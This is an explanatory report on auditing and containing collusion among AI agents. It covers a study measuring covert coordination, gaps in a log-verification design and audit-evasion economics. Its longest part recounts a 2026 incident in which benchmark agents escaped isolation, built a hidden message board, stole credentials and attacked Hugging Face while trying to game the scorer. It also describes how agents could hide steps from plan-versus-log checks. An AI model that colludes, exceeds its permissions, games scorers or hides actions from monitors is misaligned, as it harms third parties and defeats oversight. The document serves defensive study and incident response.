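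This second measure proved useful in the hospital task. When experimenters told a coalition that included the agent controlling supplies to favour itself discreetly, the coalition usually gained an advantage while the hospital's overall result stayed close to normal. Coalitions without that agent were less successful. Auditors should therefore look most closely at agents that control something the others depend on, such as the Editor with its access to the supplier file.

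The agents' messages get a separate score. Another language model, GPT-5.4, reads them and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. Keeping messages and actions apart reveals cases that either measure alone would miss:

| | The actions don't favour the group | The actions favour the group |
|---|---|---|
| The messages look collusive | Attempted collusion | Direct collusion |
| The messages look ordinary | No sign of collusion | Hidden collusion |

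In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and compared the results with runs that had only a public one. They left the agents' instructions otherwise unchanged in one condition and told the pair to maximise their joint reward in another. They tested 19 models.

| Change from runs without a private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions to collude |
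|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

An increase in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence of an effect, because about half would show some increase by chance even if the channel had none. On average, the private channel alone raised the coalition advantage by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the effect could be zero. The message score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Across these models, the private channel reliably changed the agents' messages to each other, but there is no reliable evidence that it changed their actions.

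Even the change in messages may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In one published example, an agent privately claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner choose another so that they don't duplicate work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. They had three people rate 36 transcripts. The model's ratings matched the raters' consensus about as well as one rater's did, but the raters disagreed considerably about whether messages were manipulative.

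The results differed between models:

- GPT-4.1 mini had shown a large increase in coalition advantage, so the experimenters tested it again with 50 random starting points instead of 10. The private channel raised its advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call this exploratory because they chose the model for its earlier result.
- Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low coalition advantage in all three environments, with or without instructions to collude.
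- Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote longer messages, was more willing to coordinate and got a higher message score with the private channel. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely, and its score didn't change.
- Kimi K2 agents with instructions to collude planned to do so but gained little, even when they could act first. Better actions were available, and they didn't take them.

Smaller models tended to gain more from the private channel than larger ones, so a company would have to run the test on its own models and repeat it whenever it changes models.

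In a further test, a monitor on the private channel reduced collusion by reporting on the public channel whenever it found that agents had privately coordinated their choice of tasks. For GPT-5.4 mini agents instructed to collude, the coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor was instructed to flag all private agreements about who does what, including harmless ones. The test included only agents instructed to collude, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt honest teamwork.

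These measures are harder to apply to the invoice system. Nakamura and colleagues know in advance which agents might form the coalition, whereas an auditor would have to test all 15 pairs of sub-agents. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on each task would be $1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$.

The scoring formula is also difficult to define. A natural score for the invoice task would count invoices paid on time and within budget. The payment to Harlow Paper meets both conditions even if the agents steal it, so the theft wouldn't lower the score. The formula would have to include whether the money reached the supplier, which the company can't determine from the log alone.

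### Does coordination always leave an anomaly?

ElBendary (2026) claims in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* that, under the proposed design, agents cannot coordinate outside their approved paths without leaving detectable anomalies in the logs. This would simplify the auditor's work. Every operation has a written contract, and each execution carries a tag for the business process it serves. After finishing, an agent submits the plan it followed, and a separate verifier compares that plan with the log.

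The argument has two cases. If agents coordinate through an approved operation, the log contains a tagged entry for it, so ElBendary regards the coordination as visible and not as covert collusion. If they coordinate through an unapproved operation, the log has no entry for it, so a plan that includes it won't match the log.

The redirected payment belongs to the first case. Changing an account and paying an invoice are both approved operations. The log contains both, and nothing in it counts as an anomaly. The claim can still be true, because it concerns coordination outside the approved paths, which in-scope collusion doesn't need.

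The second case seems to have a gap. Suppose the Reader leaves ledger entries in a file that no logging program watches and omits this step from its plan. Neither the plan nor the log mentions the file, so the two match. ElBendary argues that the missing log entry is itself a mismatch, but the verifier can notice the missing entry only if the plan mentions the step. The comparison will catch an agent that reports a forbidden step, and perhaps a careless agent, but not one that omits the step from its plan.

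A mismatch also has only mild consequences for a temporary agent. The verifier discards the plan instead of saving it in the agent's lasting memory, and a sub-agent that exists for an hour has little use for that memory.

ElBendary states that the argument assumes logs that no agent can tamper with, and leaves a formal treatment of them to future work. Operators have to protect the logs for this assumption to hold. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 7% of the agents' transcripts contained spoofed tool calls, according to figures in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. Storing logs where agents can't reach them protects existing entries but can't add missing ones. To expose the Reader's file, the company would need the file system itself to record every read and write.

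### When agents expect an audit

Audits can also change the behaviour they are meant to detect. Suppose that an attacker gains $g$ from a redirected payment and loses $L$ if an audit exposes it. The company audits a share $a$ of its tasks. An audit catches an open theft with probability $d$ and a concealed one with the lower probability $d'$, but concealment costs the attacker $c$. The expected gains are

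$$g - a\,d\,L \quad \text{from an open theft, and} \quad g - c - a\,d'\,L \quad \text{from a concealed one.}$$

Let $g$ be $1,900, $L$ be $10,000, $d$ be 90% and $d'$ be 20%. The table compares an attacker who can conceal the theft for $500 with one who would have to spend $1,500.

| Share of tasks audited | Concealment costs $500 | Concealment costs $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Steals openly, for an expected $1,450 | Steals openly, for an expected $1,450 |
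| 25% | Conceals the theft, for an expected $900 | Gives up, because either kind of theft has an expected loss |

More frequent audits deter one attacker and lead the other to conceal the theft. Jin and colleagues describe a related effect in their model of regulation, in which the regulator needs more enforcement to deter evasion if a firm can also use AI to make it cheaper.

Agents can conceal collusion by simple means. If the company reviews every payment made within a day of a change in bank details, the Editor can avoid review by changing the details two days before the payment. The company could vary the review period and keep it secret from the agents, including the orchestrator.

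The calculation assumes an attacker who weighs consequences. A language model that starts colluding without an attacker may not respond the same way. In the programming tests in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the threat of a review deterred only one of the main models, while a sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. Telling agents plainly which joint acts the company forbids is therefore an easy precaution, but it is unlikely to stop an agent that follows an attacker's instructions, and nobody has shown that it works on groups.

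A fall in the number of alarms may mean that fewer agents are colluding, or that audits have led colluding agents to hide it better. To help tell which, the company can stage redirected payments, using a test supplier and an account it controls, and count how many the auditors catch. Some of these payments should come several days after the change of account, because a test with only obvious cases would overstate the detection rate.

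## Investigating and stopping a joint act: the Hugging Face case of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. In ExploitGym, each agent attacks a program through one specified flaw and retrieves a hidden string, the flag, as proof of success. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet, but they got past both restrictions. Between July 11 and 13, hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

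OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, and an outside investigation appeared the same day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

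The agents clearly exceeded their authority, so this was not in-scope collusion. They also didn't form a delegation chain, because OpenAI had started them separately on separate tasks. The case therefore can't show how delegation tokens fail, but it shows what message logs can reveal about a group of agents and what can go wrong when people try to stop one.

The message board comes closest to in-scope collusion. The agents built it inside a shared service for software packages, and Wijk and colleagues report that posting required only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install a package. Those requests would have passed a check on each agent's permissions, yet together they created a channel between agents that were supposed to be isolated.

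### Nine days from the attack to its attribution

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports scanning inside OpenAI's research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents that use an improvised message board. The evaluation continues |
| July 4–7 | The service that hosts the board fails | OpenAI finds that agents have administrator access, rebuilds the service and resumes its evaluations |
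| July 8 | Agents set up a new board | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether the attack affected its own data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity at OpenAI | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
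| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and says so publicly on July 21 |

The attribution depended on details that appeared in both companies' records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service. Matching these details is like searching a joined log for a supplier's account number, except that here the log was split between two companies. OpenAI's transcripts had recorded the attack as it happened, but OpenAI didn't connect them with Hugging Face's disclosure for four days.

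Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the earlier warnings. On June 27, on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much communication between the agents mattered. They therefore addressed the agents' access but not their coordination, and agents had a new message board a day after the evaluations resumed.

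Stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out belonged to evaluations that began on July 7. The June alert was useful mainly as evidence that agents would build such a channel if they could, and that evidence applied to the next evaluation too.

By contrast, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, contained unapproved agent activity within an hour after unusual network traffic revealed it during a test. (*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described an incident involving the institute as separate from its own.) OpenAI's June alert also came from network activity, and its responders correctly identified the source. The main difference seems to have been the decision that followed. The comparison is rough, since stopping one test may be much less disruptive than stopping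 a large set of evaluations.

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. Automated monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If on-call teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI claims that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging with hindsight and doesn't report how many false alarms the monitors raise.

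An hour would still be too slow for the invoice system, where the Editor and Payer 1 need only ten minutes and the sub-agents disappear at 10 a.m. A program would have to start the response there, and people would review it afterwards.

### How the investigators rebuilt the events

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the company's logs. Those logs could show what the attacker did inside Hugging Face, but not how the agents had organised themselves. Wijk and colleagues needed records from OpenAI to determine that, and they worked on site there for six days over three visits.

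The investigators had two main sources. The first was OpenAI's July 20 copy of the message board. It contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, from which they identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.

The investigators didn't have most of these transcripts at first. OpenAI had supplied about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. Of the 15 messages that concerned Hugging Face, they could trace only 3. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

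For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board, whether or not it looked suspicious. The investigators then drew a new sample of 100 messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in this set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Both estimates are reasonable, but a sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. Finding 93 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%, and finding the agent in 99 is compatible with a true share of about 95%.

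For an auditor, the improvement from 30% to over 90% is the most useful result in the investigation. The first search was for suspicious agents, and the second was for every agent that had used the channel. In the invoice system, an auditor who collected only the Editor's and Payer 1's records would be searching the first way.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by running a command that displays the date. To check the method, they hid known times and predicted them from the surrounding ones. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, in a stretch with few known times. An error that large would make it impossible to tell whether a bank account changed before or after a payment,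 so it is much better to log the time of each action as it happens.

No one could read all the transcripts, since many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using an estimated $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. These agents made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

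There was also something of a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, while the rest ran on an internal research model. The investigators found that their analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but aren't confident they would have noticed. A company that audits its own delegation chains can reduce this risk by using a model that no agent in the chain runs on.

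### What the records established about participation and motive

The figure of 700 participants is an estimate by GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified the transcripts. The investigators also looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Over 90% joined the attack quickly, although some may have taken part only briefly.

The messages also revealed a hierarchy. One coordinating agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. The coordinator had no authority to delegate, but the other agents did what it asked, so the result looked like a delegation chain.

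Anyone on the board could post under any name, and on July 13 one agent accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began signing their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published public keys and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature proved only that the message came from whoever had claimed that name, not that the sender had any right to give orders.

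The reports differ somewhat on motive. In July, Hugging Face's view was that the agents were searching Hugging Face datasets for answers to the benchmark (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, a check OpenAI had not switched on.

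To test this explanation, an analysis agent labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
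| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The analysis agent judged that about 60% of the agents were motivated primarily by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. Nearly all of these agents wanted both, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

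This kind of evidence exists only because OpenAI had kept the agents' reasoning. The messages on the board could show who gave instructions and who shared credentials, but they would have been much weaker evidence of why each agent joined. If every request the agents make is permitted, their reasoning might be the only record that distinguishes an agent that colluded knowingly from one that was tricked.

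### What stayed uncertain

The investigators found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. They can't rule out more convincing ones, and their classifier missed at least one case they knew about from other evidence.

Some records were also missing. When the system reset an agent's working environment, the most recent part of its transcript disappeared. The investigators estimate that they lost 3–4% of the activity this way. Some agents communicated elsewhere, for example by sharing files through outside services. OpenAI copied the board a day after agents had regained administrator access to the service that hosted it. The investigators think agents probably didn't alter the messages, but they couldn't check because they had no transcripts from that day.

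No one knows why the attack faded when it did. At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later, so neither company's response deserves credit for stopping the whole group.

According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour. This investigation did not cover that question. OpenAI did its own analysis and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Outsiders haven't confirmed this finding.

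### Preserving records before the agents notice

If a company suspects collusion, it should first copy the records of every agent that could have taken part, and only then revoke access, because revocation warns the agents. When Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working, and one posted the news on the board. An agent could have used that moment to delete evidence or warn an accomplice.

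The obvious objection is that the damage continues while somebody copies files. In the invoice system, the company can avoid most of this conflict by pausing the agents instead of revoking their tokens first. A paused agent can't pay, delete or warn. The order would be:

1. The payment service, the supplier file and the mail service hold any new request from the task.
2. The software that runs the agents pauses the orchestrator and all six sub-agents at the same moment.
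3. It copies their messages, reasoning, tokens and working memory to a store that no agent can reach.
4. The company revokes the grants, and only then begins to question agents or restart work.

Step 2 includes agents that nobody suspects. The orchestrator has to stop because it could create a new Editor, and the siblings have to stop because the company doesn't yet know which agents belong to the coalition. The company also can't count on an honest sibling to report the others. A search of all the transcripts in the Hugging Face case found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them alerted anyone.

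The company also has to search the places where agents leave things for each other. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different internal model, found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to widen its containment too. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 it found another version still running.

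Most alarms will probably be false, so the first response should be easy to reverse. Pausing seven agents for half an hour makes some payments late, but deleting them would lose their unfinished work and the evidence.

### Short-lived tokens and revocation

AIP has no working revocation and relies instead on tokens that last less than an hour. Suppose that the company becomes suspicious at 9:25, after Payer 1 has paid $1,900 and Payer 2 has paid $1,800. The tokens remain valid for another 35 minutes. If the runtime holds each Payer to its limit, the three can still pay out

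$$100 + 200 + 2{,}000 = \$2{,}300.$$

With the shared balance, the figure falls to $1,300. The company can still pause the agents, but any token copied elsewhere will work until 10 a.m., because AIP doesn't prevent replay.

Agents can do a great deal in less than an hour. Three hours after the first message on the July board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, or almost 400 an hour.

AgentCap checks for revocation at every hop of the chain. This suits a response to suspected collusion because all six sub-agents' chains pass through the orchestrator's grant. If the company revokes that grant, the verifier should refuse the next request from each sub-agent, and the company doesn't first have to work out which ones were colluding. However, verifiers need up-to-date revocation information, so they can't decide entirely offline. The company must also choose what verifiers do when that information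 is unavailable. Refusing every request stops honest work, while allowing them gives a coalition a reason to attack the revocation service.

Neither approach would have been enough against the agents in July. They used credentials they had found exposed on the internet, which were not part of any delegation chain that OpenAI could revoke. They had also stolen a signing key, which they could use to issue new administrator credentials after losing the old ones. If a coalition may have accessed a signing key, the company has to replace the key as well as revoke the tokens. Revocation also never reverses an action, so only the bank can recover the $1,900 that is already in account X at 9:25.

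### Holding someone responsible when the proof covers a group

Even with the agents' reasoning, the investigators couldn't check 700 agents one by one. The agents' conduct also varied. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Another, which had been central to the attack, vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account. An auditor would therefore be wrong to treat everyone on the board as equally guilty, or to judge the second agent by its veto alone.

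How much this matters depends on what the company wants to do. It doesn't need to know which agents were guilty to suspend them or withdraw their permissions. It can act against the whole blame set and restore the honest agents later. OpenAI took a similar approach on July 25, when it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, regardless of which agents had joined the attack. That made sense because about 95% of the attackers ran on the same model. Removing only the agents with proven roles would have left a model that could produce more attackers.

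To repair the system, investigators need to know what caused the joint act more than who was guilty. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents given these tasks had a reason to look for help, and the shared service gave them a way to find it. Changing either condition would affect every later agent, guilty or not. The equivalent in the invoice system would be to bar everyone in the chain from approving a change of bank details, even if the company never learns whether Payer 1 knew about the theft.

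Compensation, however, can't come from a sub-agent, which has no money and stops existing at 10 a.m. If all the agents belong to one company, that company chose the model, wrote the grants and has to answer to Harlow Paper, so it doesn't need to divide the blame among them. The division matters when the Editor and Payer 1 belong to different operators, because an audit that names both agents but can't establish which was responsible doesn't show which operator should pay. The operators should therefore agree beforehand how to share such a loss and who must preserve which records. Otherwise, an operator whose agent was guilty could benefit from having kept no records.
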